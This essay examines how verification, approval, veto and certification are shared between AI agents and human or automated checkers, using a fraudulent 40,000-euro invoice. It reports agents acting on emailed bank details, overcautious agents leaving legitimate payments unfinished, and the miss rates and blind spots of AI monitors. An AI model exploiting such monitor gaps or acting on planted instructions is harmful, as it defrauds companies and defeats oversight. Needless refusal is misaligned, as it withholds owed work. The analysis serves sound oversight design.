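# Dividing verification, approval and veto between AI agents and people

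## Where an AI agent's action can be checked, and by whom

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions through software tools, with little or no step-by-step instruction. An action here means a single step that changes something outside the agent, such as a payment, a deletion or a message. Companies now use agents to pay invoices, change software and sort job applications. A person, a second AI model or a fixed program (ordinary software that applies the same rule every time) has to check what the agents do. Checkers differ in their powers. An employee may be able to find out that a payment is wrong but be unable to stop it. Banks and armed forces divided such powers between people long before AI agents existed, but they relied on assumptions that agents do not always meet.

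### How an agent acts

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes an agent's work as a loop in which the model plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it has finished the task or needs a person's input. The model cannot access a bank account by itself, for example. It produces a request, and the software around it, called the harness, determines what happens to that request.

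In a typical payment, a person gives the agent a goal, and the model writes out a proposed action in a fixed format that includes the operation, the payee, the account number and the sum. The harness compares the proposal with its rules and, if they allow it, passes it to the bank's software with the company's credentials. The bank's software moves the money and returns a receipt or an error, which the model reads before it proposes the next step. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats the model, the harness and the environment (the outside systems that change) as separate because a proposal can be checked before it becomes an action.

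### The invoice

Suppose a company's accounts agent is asked to pay a 40,000 euro invoice from a regular supplier. In the inbox it finds the invoice and an email, apparently from the supplier, with new bank details. The agent can now change the account number in the supplier's record and order the payment.

The email may be genuine, since suppliers do change banks, or it may come from a thief who has broken into the supplier's mailbox or imitated its address. This fraud is called business email compromise. IC3, the FBI's centre for internet crime complaints, puts the losses for 2025 at $3 billion, second only to investment fraud. The standard defence is to call the supplier on the number already on file, never the number in the email.

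Agents do not reliably take that precaution. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) describes a run in which an agent read an emailed request to update a woman's bank account and looked for her in the staff spreadsheet. It didn't find her name, so it added a row for her with the account number from the email.

*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested 12 models as agents in simulated companies. In the payment tasks, the agent had to establish, among other things, whether anyone had confirmed the bank details through the channel on file. Each suspicious task was paired with a legitimate one that had the same business aim. Across all six task families, including payment fraud, agents avoided the forbidden action in 88.0% of suspicious runs, and individual models ranged from 62.7% to 99.1%. The two safest models left 11.6% and 15.8% of the legitimate tasks unfinished, so their caution also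 left some suppliers without money they were owed.

The invoice is also hard to check because the confirmation is missing from the company's files, but nothing in them proves the email false. In a follow-up with six models, Zhao and Lin found forbidden actions in 3.5% of runs when the records ruled the action out, and in 10.3% when the deciding record was missing. That gap nearly vanished when four privacy tasks were excluded, so it may not carry over to payments. The simulated companies also lacked, by design, a software control that would have stopped the forbidden action, so the figures describe agents that nobody else is checking.

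### Five points for a check

A check on the invoice can happen at any of five points, from when the company sets up the agent to when an auditor reviews the accounts. The checker sees different information and can take different actions at each point.

| Point | A person | A second model | A fixed program |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the company grants authority | Decides what the agent may pay, and up to what sum | Reads the agent's instructions and flags gaps, such as silence on changed bank details | Enforces the limit and withholds every other tool and credential |
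| Before the action | Sees the proposed payment, can ring the supplier, releases or holds the money | Compares the payment with what the user asked for and blocks it if the two do not fit | Compares the account number with the one on file and blocks a mismatch |
| During the run | Watches the steps and interrupts | Reads each step and raises an alarm or halts the run | Counts steps, sums or refusals and halts at a threshold |
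| After the result | Reads the receipt and asks the bank to recall the money | Compares the agent's report with the bank's record | Matches the ledger against the bank statement |
| In a later audit | Questions staff and changes the rules | Reads thousands of old runs and picks out odd ones | Lists every payment that followed a change of bank details |

Checking at the point where authority is granted takes the least work, because a person does it once for many payments. Users of Anthropic's products can, for instance, set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". But the person who sets the limits has not seen the email. Instructions in ordinary language also leave a lot open. "Settle this invoice" does not specify whether the agent may edit the supplier's record. Zhu and Cai therefore want such instructions turned into limits that software can enforce, with named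 resources, permitted operations, ceilings on value and time, and a list of cases that need approval. Those limits can become outdated. In one of Zhao and Lin's tasks, a supervisor with a standing limit of 100,000 asks for approval of a payment of 86,400, but a newer notice has cut the limit to 50,000. A fixed program still using the old limit would let that payment through.

Just before the agent pays, the checker can see the actual account number and the money has not left yet. Even a simple rule can work fairly well at this point. Holding any payment to an unfamiliar account until someone has phoned the supplier would catch the fraud without any understanding of emails. The rule fails if the agent is allowed to edit the supplier's record first, because the new number then matches the record, so it has to cover edits as well as payments.

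A second model at this point can judge cases for which nobody wrote a rule, but its judgment depends heavily on what it can read. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a checker for the company's coding agent, Claude Code, that reads only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It does not see the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve a bad action, or the documents the agent has read, which might contain planted instructions. In the invoice case, such a checker would see the instruction to pay and the proposed payment to an account number, but not the email that the number came from. Anthropic openly accepts that the checker cannot tell whether the agent looked up a detail the user never mentioned or made it up.

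People face a similar choice between detail and overview. Claude Code can ask its user to approve a whole plan instead of each action separately. Zhu and Cai point out that someone who approves a plan cannot catch an error in the details of one step, while someone who sees every step may miss the one that matters among hundreds. For example, a user could reasonably approve a plan to pay a supplier's invoice without seeing that the account number is fraudulent.

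Watching during the run suits long tasks with many small steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code let it run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% among users who had run around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which fits both trends. A program can also do the watching. In Claude Code's auto mode, it stops the agent and brings in a person after refusing three actions in a row or twenty in total. Watching is much less useful for a bank transfer, because all the harm happens in a single step.

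A check made after an action can use evidence that does not depend on the agent's own account, such as a receipt or a database entry. In software this is often early enough, because a programmer can undo a bad change. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, although Claude did the classifying and nearly half of the actions were software engineering. Payments can be harder to reverse. Those in *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a fraud-detection benchmark for agents that spend money, are final once settled. Matching the ledger against the bank statement may also miss a fraud. If the agent has changed the supplier's record, both will show 40,000 euros going to the same wrong account, and the company will learn of the fraud when the real supplier asks for its money.

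An audit comes months later, too late to save the 40,000 euros, but it can find the pattern across many payments and show that the rule on bank details has a gap. Other people decide whether to fix it. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *Framework for the Evaluation of Internal Control Systems* (1998), a consultation draft, describes troubled banks whose auditors had reported problems that managers did not correct.

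### "In the loop" and "on the loop"

People overseeing automated systems are usually described as "in the loop" or "on the loop". A system waits for a person in the loop to complete their step before it continues, while a person on the loop watches the system, which carries on unless they step in.

Phrases such as "human in the loop" indicate where a person is in the process but not what power they have. Zhu and Cai count seven positions that "human in the loop" can cover: setting the goal, approving a plan, confirming a transaction, monitoring, intervening, inspecting the final product and investigating an incident. Anthropic reports that 73% of the actions in its sample appeared to have a person in the loop "in some way", which could mean any of these positions.

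A clerk who must click a button before a payment of 40,000 euros goes out is in the loop. She may be free to refuse, or her click may only record that she has seen the payment. Her manager may or may not be able to release it over her objection. A colleague on the loop might have a button that freezes the transfer, or just a screen and a telephone. If either of them is told after an irreversible payment has gone out, Zhu and Cai would call that notification, not control.

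### Two parties for one transaction

Separation of duties is the rule that no single party may both authorise and carry out a sensitive transaction. Banks usually apply it through maker-checker, in which one employee enters a payment and another releases it. A cheque that needs two signatures works the same way. Accountants extend the rule to whole departments, so that the person who authorises spending does not also hold the money, keep the books or reconcile them. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision named the lack of such separation as a major factor in the large losses it had studied.

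The two-person rule for nuclear weapons is stricter. In a Minuteman missile launch centre, both officers must agree that an order is valid by comparing its code with one in a sealed envelope, which is kept in a safe with two locks. Each officer can open only one lock. The officers must then turn their launch keys at the same moment, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both. A crew in a second launch centre must do the same before the missiles launch. These steps establish that the order is authentic. It is not the crew's job to judge whether the order is wise, and the rule places no check on the president who gives it.

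Both practices assumed that the two parties were separate people, which is why the distance between the key slots works. They also assumed that each person could recognise a wrong step by the other, which the US Air Force explicitly requires. A dishonest clerk had to find a colleague willing to join in, and risk being reported for asking. Both people also had a job, and perhaps their liberty, to lose.

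A company can apply the rule to agents without meeting these conditions. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) describes an accounts system with one agent to read invoices, another to validate them against orders and contracts, and another to execute payments. An organisation chart would show these duties as separate, but if the same model runs all three agents, an email that misleads one may well mislead the others. Zhu and Cai warn that copies of one model under different job titles do not automatically supply independent evidence. Using an agent as the maker and a person as the checker restores two distinct parties, but the person then has to check a stream of machine-produced work.

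### How checkers go wrong

People who check machines are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. In one experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine shut it down, though the same pilots insisted in interviews that they would not. A clerk shows the same bias if she reads the agent's summary, "bank details updated, payment ready", without opening the email.

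Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes with answering many permission requests. It builds up, whereas automation bias can affect even the first request. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. That figure is not by itself proof of fatigue, because attentive users would also accept 93% of requests if that share were sound. Distinguishing between the two explanations requires experiments in which the researchers know which requests were harmful.

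That knowledge gives two error rates, which apply equally to people, models and programs:

- The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful actions that a checker lets through.
- The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of sound actions that it blocks.

Either figure is worthless alone. A checker that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero, and one that approves everything never raises a false alarm. In between, improving one rate tends to worsen the other. The first stage of Anthropic's model checker, a quick filter with instructions to err towards blocking, stopped 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of those in which the agent had really overstepped. With a slower second look at whatever the filter had flagged, false alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. (The miss rates rest on only 52 cases, so they are rough.)

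When harm is rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose a payment checker had a false-alarm rate of 0.4% and missed 17% of frauds, and one payment in a thousand were fraudulent. Out of 10,000 payments, it would catch about 8 of the 10 frauds and block about 40 sound payments. A clerk investigating these alarms would find nothing wrong five times out of six, and would likely start to check less carefully.

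### More actions than people can review

A hypothetical agent that handles 500 invoices a day, with six actions for each, takes 3,000 actions a day. Reviewing them all at half a minute each would take 25 hours, the full working day of about three clerks. The pressure on real reviewers is growing. Anthropic found that the share of projects with signs of coding agents on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, had more than doubled since late 2025.

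Human involvement also falls as tasks get more complex. In Anthropic's sample, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some form of it, against 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic says this is partly because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. It argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and does not require approving every action. That seems right for a long programming job, but it leaves out the hard part for the accounts agent, which is picking the one payment with a changed account number out of the day's 3,000 actions before the money goes.

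## How verification, approval and veto differ

A clerk who notices the changed account number on the 40,000 euro invoice may hold any of several powers over the payment. These powers differ in whether the holder decides or only reports, what happens if the holder stays silent, and whether anyone can overrule the holder.

### Five powers over one invoice

Verification is finding out whether a claim about an action or result is true. The clerk verifies the new bank details by ringing the supplier on the number already on file. Verifying them does not itself give her any say over the payment. If she learns that the supplier never changed banks but she has no power to hold the payment, the money still leaves on schedule unless someone else acts on what she found.

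Approval is permission that an action needs before it can go ahead. If the clerk holds this power and does nothing, the payment is not made. She can also approve the payment without ringing anyone to check the account number, so a record of her approval does not necessarily mean the number was verified.

A veto is the power to stop an action that would otherwise go ahead. Here the payment waits in a queue until five o'clock and then goes out unless the clerk cancels it. If she cancels only that transfer, an agent that still has the goal of settling the invoice could try again in two instalments. A veto on every payment to the new account would stop that too. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' permissions, recommends that tools let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

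Override is the power to replace or reverse another party's decision, including a veto. A finance director overrides a clerk by releasing a payment the clerk has held or by canceling one the clerk has approved.

Certification is a formal statement that a requirement has been met, and others may rely on it. The clerk might sign a form stating that she confirmed the account by phone, and the treasury department might then pay without calling the supplier again. A certificate can also cover a whole agent. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose that an outside body test an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate. The certificate would hold only for the tools and environment the body had examined, so a developer who gave the agent a new tool would have to renew it.

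| Power | Decides or reports? | If the holder stays silent | Can anyone overrule the holder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Reports | Nothing changes | Anyone with power over the payment can ignore the finding |
| Approval | Decides | The payment waits | Only someone with an override |
| Veto | Decides | The payment goes out | Only someone with an override |
| Override | Decides | The earlier decision stands | Only someone with a further override, if the company has created one |
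| Certification | Reports | No certificate exists, and the payment waits only if a rule demands one | Others can disregard the certificate or pay without it |

Approval and veto differ only in the column on silence. Certification is harder to classify because its effect depends on rules that other people make. If the payment software rejects any transfer without a signed form, the person who signs the forms has the power of approval in practice, even though the form only reports that somebody phoned the supplier. The finance director may be able to order the payment without the form, but her order cannot change whether the call took place.

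### Scales of automation and autonomy

Engineers have usually described the division of work between people and machines with a single scale. The best known has ten levels and comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. At level 1 the person does everything, and at the next few levels the computer suggests what to do. At level 5 the computer acts if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person time to stop it before it acts. From level 7 upwards it acts first, and the levels differ mainly in whether it tells the person afterwards.

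Level 5 requires the person's approval and level 6 gives the person a veto, so silence prevents the action at level 5 but allows it at level 6. Moving from level 7 to level 8 takes away information, but the person has no power to stop the action at either level. Because the ladder covers only one person and one computer, it has no place for a director who overrules the clerk or an outside body that certifies the agent.

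*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the single scale of automation into four, one each for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. One system can automate each of these to a different degree. An accounts agent could collect the emails and compare the account numbers by itself, yet wait for a person before it pays. This improves on a single scale, where "highly automated" would describe both this agent and one that pays without approval. Verification belongs mostly to gathering and analysing, while approval and veto apply to choosing and carrying out. The model still does not show how several checkers share those powers.

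For AI agents, Feng and colleagues define five levels by the role that is left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They treat the level as a choice by the developer, separate from how capable the agent is, because a developer can make even a very capable agent ask before every step. Each role is a bundle of powers:

- An operator directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
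- A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over its part at any time.
- A consultant can comment on the plan, request changes and pause the agent, but may have no means of taking over.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs something such as a password, or wants a consequential action signed off.
- An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

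The observer can therefore veto the agent's activity only as a whole. To stop the 40,000-euro payment, she would have to shut down the agent, which would also stop it from processing the rest of the day's invoices.

The approver's power is also limited. The user can list in advance which actions need approval, but the agent has to recognise any other consequential action itself, which Feng and colleagues say may be difficult to do reliably. For example, an agent that treats new bank details as routine won't ask for approval. The approver is also not necessarily a person, because a user in this scheme can be another AI agent.

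An agent's level of autonomy is also a poor measure of how much damage it can do. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs unsupervised in the background but has only a calculator, so it is highly autonomous and nearly harmless. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which adapts their levels, treats who must approve an action and whether anyone can undo it as separate questions. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the agents that companies build for themselves, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. Autonomy is a reasonable part of such a rating, but used alone it would put the calculator agent under closer scrutiny than an agent that can empty the company's account after one careless approval.

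A plain list of powers avoids some of these problems. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a paper on control software for robots, offers five settings for human authority: approval before every execution, approval only in high-risk situations, the power to pause or stop at any time, the power to take direct control, and inspection afterwards. A company that used such a list for its accounts agent would at least have to write down whether the clerk can stop a payment, which "level 4" does not specify.

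### Two approvals or one

Companies that add a second checker for large payments have to decide how to combine the two answers. The economists Sah and Stiglitz compared two ways of doing this in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (working paper, 1985; *American Economic Review*, 1986). In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if both evaluators approve it. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough, so the second evaluator can still approve a project that the first rejected. They had bureaucracies and markets in mind, but the arithmetic applies to any two checkers.

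If two checkers each pass an action independently with probability p, the action passes both with probability p². If either approval suffices, it passes with probability p + (1 − p)p, which is p(2 − p). A checker that passes 95% of sound actions and 20% of harmful ones has a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 20%.

| Arrangement | Sound actions that pass | Harmful actions that pass |
|---|---|---|
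| One checker | 95% | 20% |
| Two checkers, both must approve | 90.25% | 4% |
| Two checkers, either suffices | 99.75% | 36% |
| Three checkers, any two must approve | 99.3% | 10.4% |

Requiring both approvals lets through a fifth as many harmful actions, but nearly doubles the share of sound actions that the company blocks. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common harmful actions are and how much damage each kind of mistake does.

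Suppose that 1% of actions are harmful, so 10,000 actions include 100 harmful ones and 9,900 sound ones. One checker lets through 20 of the harmful actions and two let through 4, so requiring a second approval stops 16 more. But it also blocks about 470 more sound actions, because 9,405 pass one checker and only about 8,935 pass both. The second approval is worthwhile if letting a harmful action through is more than about 29 times as bad as blocking a sound one.

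In general, let h be the share of actions that are harmful, m the probability that a checker passes a harmful action and s the probability that it passes a sound one. Let H be the cost of letting a harmful action through and B the cost of blocking a sound one. A second required approval pays, before the checker's own cost, when

h × m(1 − m) × H > (1 − h) × s(1 − s) × B.

With the numbers above, H/B has to exceed (0.99 × 0.0475) / (0.01 × 0.16), or 29.4. This threshold depends heavily on how rare harm is. It rises to almost 300 if one action in a thousand is harmful, and falls to about 2.7 if one in ten is.

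The same threshold determines whether both checkers should have to approve or one approval should be enough. Sah and Stiglitz explain this with the projects that get mixed reviews. The rule for combining the checkers' decisions matters only when one approves and the other refuses, so the choice depends on whether such cases are worth accepting on the whole. In the example, the checkers would split on about 940 sound actions and 32 harmful ones, which is again a ratio of 29 to 1. If a harmful action costs the company more than 29 times as much as refusing a sound one, it should require both approvals. Below that ratio, either approval should be enough. As long as the second checker is free, using only one is never the best of the three arrangements.

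In a hierarchy, the second checker has to look at every action the first one passed, or 9,425 out of every 10,000. Suppose each look takes 1 euro's worth of a clerk's time, and a wrongly blocked payment costs 20 euros in delay and phone calls. A second approval is then worthwhile if a harmful payment would lose the company more than about 1,180 euros, or about 590 euros if the clerk's time is left out. On these assumptions, the company should require a second approval for large payments, such as a 40,000 euro invoice, but not for small ones, such as a 300 euro invoice.

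Requiring a third approval would stop only about 3 more harmful actions in 10,000 and block another 447 sound ones, so it would be worthwhile only if a harmful action were about 140 times as bad as a blocked sound one. As the table shows, requiring two approvals out of three stops more harmful actions and blocks fewer sound ones than a single checker does. *Human fallibility and economic organization* (1985), a companion paper on the same model, concludes that if cost were no limit, enough checkers in a suitable arrangement could decide perfectly, however fallible each of them is, provided they do better than chance.

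All these figures assume that the checkers err independently, so that a harmful payment that gets past the first is no more likely than any other to get past the second. If both made exactly the same mistakes, the second checker would add no protection, and 20% of harmful actions would still get through.

The figures also assume that a checker behaves the same way in every arrangement. Sah and Stiglitz drop this assumption in the second half of their paper. A checker who knows that a colleague will look at everything she passes has good reason to be more lenient, while one whose approval is final has reason to be strict. In a special case they solve fully, where good projects gain as much as bad ones lose, the best hierarchy for a mostly good set of projects has two checkers who are both as lenient as possible. Neither ever refuses a good project, and a bad one still has to get past both.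 A company that adds a second approver may therefore find that the first becomes more lenient. If each passed 30% of harmful actions, 9% would get through instead of 4%.

Vetoes fit into the same model. Sah and Stiglitz show that, leaving aside the costs of coordination, requiring both checkers to approve gives the same result as letting either veto. This holds only if both checkers respond to every action.

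### Deadlines, comments and standing permissions

Suppose the company asks the clerk to approve each payment but treats an hour's silence as consent. She then has a veto with a one-hour window, like level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's ladder, because the payment goes through unless she objects. Her screen has an "approve" button, but pressing it only sends the money sooner. The company will probably still record the result as an approval.

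The difference can be large. Suppose the clerk has the same error rates as the checker in the example and fails to reach 30% of the requests within the hour. If unanswered payments waited for her, 14% of the harmful ones and 66.5% of the sound ones would go out in that time. If silence counted as consent, 44% of the harmful ones and 96.5% of the sound ones would go out. The company may sensibly prefer consent by silence for small payments that it can easily recover. For large payments the rule is dangerous, because a thief could get one through by requesting it when the clerk is away. A rule that treats requests as refused after an hour without an answer still requires approval, but sets a deadline for it.

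A reviewer who may only comment has only the power to verify. The consultant in Feng and colleagues' scheme can also pause the agent, which amounts to a temporary veto. Suppose a commenter writes "do not pay this" and the agent disagrees. If the agent can reply that the email looks genuine and then pay, she has only reported a concern. If the harness holds the payment until someone marks her comment as resolved, she has a veto, and whoever may resolve the comment can override it. Her veto is useless if the agent can resolve comments itself.

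Permission given in advance is the hardest of these cases. Suppose that in January a manager allows the agent to pay any invoice below 5,000 euros to an account on file. In June the agent pays one for 3,000 euros, and nobody looks at it. The payment was approved, because it could not have gone out without the manager's permission. But she approved a class of payments, and something else had to decide whether this payment belonged to that class. A fixed program can do that by checking the amount and the account number. If the manager had instead allowed "routine invoices" and left the agent to judge what is routine, the agent would in effect be approving its own payments. In either case, the payment goes out unless the manager stops it, so she has at most a veto over any single payment, and only if she sees it in time.

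A standing permission can also give a very simple system real authority. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of software that keeps computer services running, describes a controller that has no general ability to diagnose faults but may carry out one recovery step that people approved beforehand. This controller has more authority than a far more capable system that investigates faults but may only read data.

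Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a common way of combining standing permissions with approvals on the spot. The harness checks each action first against a list of things the agent may never do, then against a list of things it may always do, and sends whatever remains to a person. In the accounts department, the first list could include editing a supplier's bank details and the second small payments to known accounts, which would leave the 40,000 euro invoice for the clerk. The prohibitions come first so that a broad permission cannot override them.

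People disagree about where to draw the line between the second list and the person. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) would allow low-risk reading under a standing permission but require fresh approval for every payment, deletion, change of permissions, software deployment and message to outsiders. A company that pays 500 invoices a day would therefore face at least 500 approval requests a day. According to the paper, it is unresolved how to set the number of prompts so that people neither approve mechanically nor hear of an action too late.

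One experiment suggests that when people set rules for an agent in advance, most unwanted actions go ahead because users approve them when asked, not because the rules already allowed them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had participants write rules that allowed a category of actions, prohibited it, or told the agent to ask each time. These rules blocked fewer unwanted actions than either of two other designs, though only the difference from case-by-case approval remained statistically significant after correction. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead under the rules, 15 ran automatically, without anyone reviewing them, and users approved the other 133 when an "ask" rule prompted them.

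Stricter rules would not have been a simple remedy, because three of the categories contained both unwanted actions and actions that the task required. Forbidding a whole category to stop the unwanted actions could also block the required ones. For example, a "payments to suppliers" category would cover payments on both real and fraudulent invoices.

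## When a human approval counts as a decision

The users who approved unwanted actions in the experiment on permission rules could have refused, but it is less clear that they decided anything. The difference matters legally because several laws treat a decision differently if a person took part in it.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. For instance, top executives often have the right to reject a division's projects but rubber-stamp them.

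In their model, a superior and a subordinate face several projects that look alike until someone investigates them. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If she is informed, she picks the project she likes best, which is worth B to her. If only he is informed, he proposes the one he likes best, which is worth αB to her on average. The number α is above 0 and at most 1, and measures how far their interests agree. Leaving out the cost of her effort, she can expect

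E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

The second term comes from rubber-stamping. An uninformed superior accepts the proposal because it is worth something to her on average, while a project she picked blindly could be a disaster. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E) × e. For an agent that always has a proposal, e is 1, so if a clerk looks into one payment in ten for herself, the agent has real authority over the other nine.

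Suppose the clerk's screen shows only "regular supplier, 40,000 euros, ready to pay". The email with the new bank details came from a thief, but the agent would have written the same line if it had been genuine. The clerk can approve or refuse, but her answer can't depend on whether the money is going to a thief, because the screen is the same either way. She has formal authority over the payment but no real authority, and the thief has some of the real authority because the thief's email supplied the account number.

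If the line also includes the fact that the bank details changed today, the clerk has a reason to ring the supplier, and she gains real authority when the supplier answers. But if the line includes a statement that the supplier has confirmed the change, it could discourage her from calling. Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the other party can verify instantly and at no cost, from soft information, which is only a suggestion. The agent's statement that the supplier confirmed the change is soft, while the old account number is hard as long as the clerk can see it and the agent has not overwritten it.

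Approving without looking is sometimes sensible. Suppose again that one payment in a thousand is fraudulent and that wrongly blocking a sound one costs 20 euros. Blindly approving a 300 euro invoice then costs 30 cents on average, while blocking it costs about 20 euros. For a 40,000 euro invoice, blind approval costs 40 euros on average, so the clerk should hold the payment or ring the supplier. A fixed program could apply the same cut-off to the same line of text, so a clerk who does no more than that adds nothing to the program.

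Overload and urgency both shift real authority to the subordinate. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors who get involved only when the annual report arrives, and then have little choice but to accept it. A clerk who first hears of an invoice when the approval request appears is in a similar position, which a thief can make worse by marking the invoice urgent.

Among people, this loss of control has a benefit. A subordinate who expects his superior to overrule him has less reason to investigate, so a superior who is too busy to interfere may get better proposals. Aghion and Tirole show that, in a sense, the best organisations always run overloaded. This argument is much weaker for AI agents, because there is no obvious reason why an accounts agent would read invoices less carefully when a clerk often overrules it. A company that overloads its human approvers saves their time but should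 not expect better work from the agent.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Information is only part of what an approver needs. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person achieves it only if four conditions hold:

- Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects.
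- Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including which action would prevent the harm.
- Self-control is the ability to choose any available course of action and carry it out.
- Fitting intentions are aims that suit the role, which here means wanting to reduce the risk.

Four clerks could each let the fraudulent payment through because they lack just one of these.

Anna rings the supplier, learns that the email is false and presses "reject". She lacks causal power, because the button only adds a note to a log and the payment still goes out at five o'clock. Sterz and colleagues call such a button a pseudo-option.

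Ben's button works, he has plenty of time, and he wants to catch fraud. But he lacks epistemic access, because the company doesn't let him see the mailbox or the supplier's record, and the agent's summary looks normal.

Carla sees that the account numbers differ and means to hold the payment, but it is her four-hundredth request of a long shift and she clicks "approve" out of habit. She lacks self-control in this sense. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind will wander. Epistemic access may soon fail too, because an inattentive person misses the facts.

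David knows everything Carla knows and is wide awake. His manager judges him by how many invoices he pays on time, so he lets the payment through. His intentions do not fit the role, and the same would be true if he were the thief's accomplice.

Real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, is roughly causal power combined with epistemic access. Aghion and Tirole take the superior's aims as given and examine whether the subordinate shares them. Sterz and colleagues add that the overseer's aims may be the problem.

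They also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. By that standard, only David is responsible for the loss, although both he and Anna were useless as checks. If this is right, a company cannot make an employee morally responsible for a payment just by recording her name beside it.

One weak point in the argument is its definition of epistemic access, which requires the person to actually have the knowledge. Suppose Ben could have opened the email with two clicks but did not bother. On a strict reading he was not responsible, because he lacked the knowledge, but most people would blame him. It makes more sense to count facts a person could easily have found when assigning blame, even though only what he knew when he approved matters for effectiveness.

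The conditions can also affect each other. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study in which people oversaw a system and a drone crashed, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These self-reports suggest that a person without a meaningful choice may stop thinking of the outcome as her concern, but they do not establish that the participants knew less.

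Requiring approvers to explain their decisions can help or harm oversight. Sterz and colleagues expect people who have to justify their conduct to pay more attention. But if the company demands a report only when someone overrides the system, an approver who can't easily put her doubts into words may let a bad output stand. Asking for reasons for a sample of approvals as well would reduce the pressure to approve. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that designers may be unable to stop people with bad intentions, but can encourage good intentions by making the work satisfying.

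### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

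Article 22 protects individuals, so it would rarely apply to paying a supplier company's invoice, but it could easily apply to an agent that sorts job applications. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention and the automatic refusal of an online credit application as examples.

The word "solely" in Article 22 gives companies a reason to add a person to the process. If a recruiter's click makes her part of the decision, Article 22 doesn't apply. The article doesn't define how much she has to do to count as part of the decision.

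The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with a related problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (7 December 2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling after a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and wanted some of it erased. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but called the individual factors and their weights a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

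The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The CJEU reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had not taken the decision, and the bank could not explain it because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The Court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

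In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the bank had formal authority and the Court looked at who had real authority. The ruling is less useful for judging a particular approver because, as Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, the Court relied on the referring court's account of how banks behave. It also set no percentage above which reliance becomes "strong". A bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score may be following the score blindly, or may be checking each case and finding the score usually right. The worry about a gap between two companies is also weaker when one company both calculates the score and makes the decision.

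Suppose an agent ranks 400 job applications and a recruiter interviews the top 20. She has real authority over who among the 20 gets the job, but nobody has considered the other 380, even if she signs the whole list. On the Court's reasoning, the ranking seems to be the decision for those 380 people. If the company says its hiring has a human in the loop, that is true for only 5% of its applicants.

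### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new text moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) adds that the new text could have made automated decisions easier to justify under the exception for contracts. The first compromise draft in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, dropped the rewrite.

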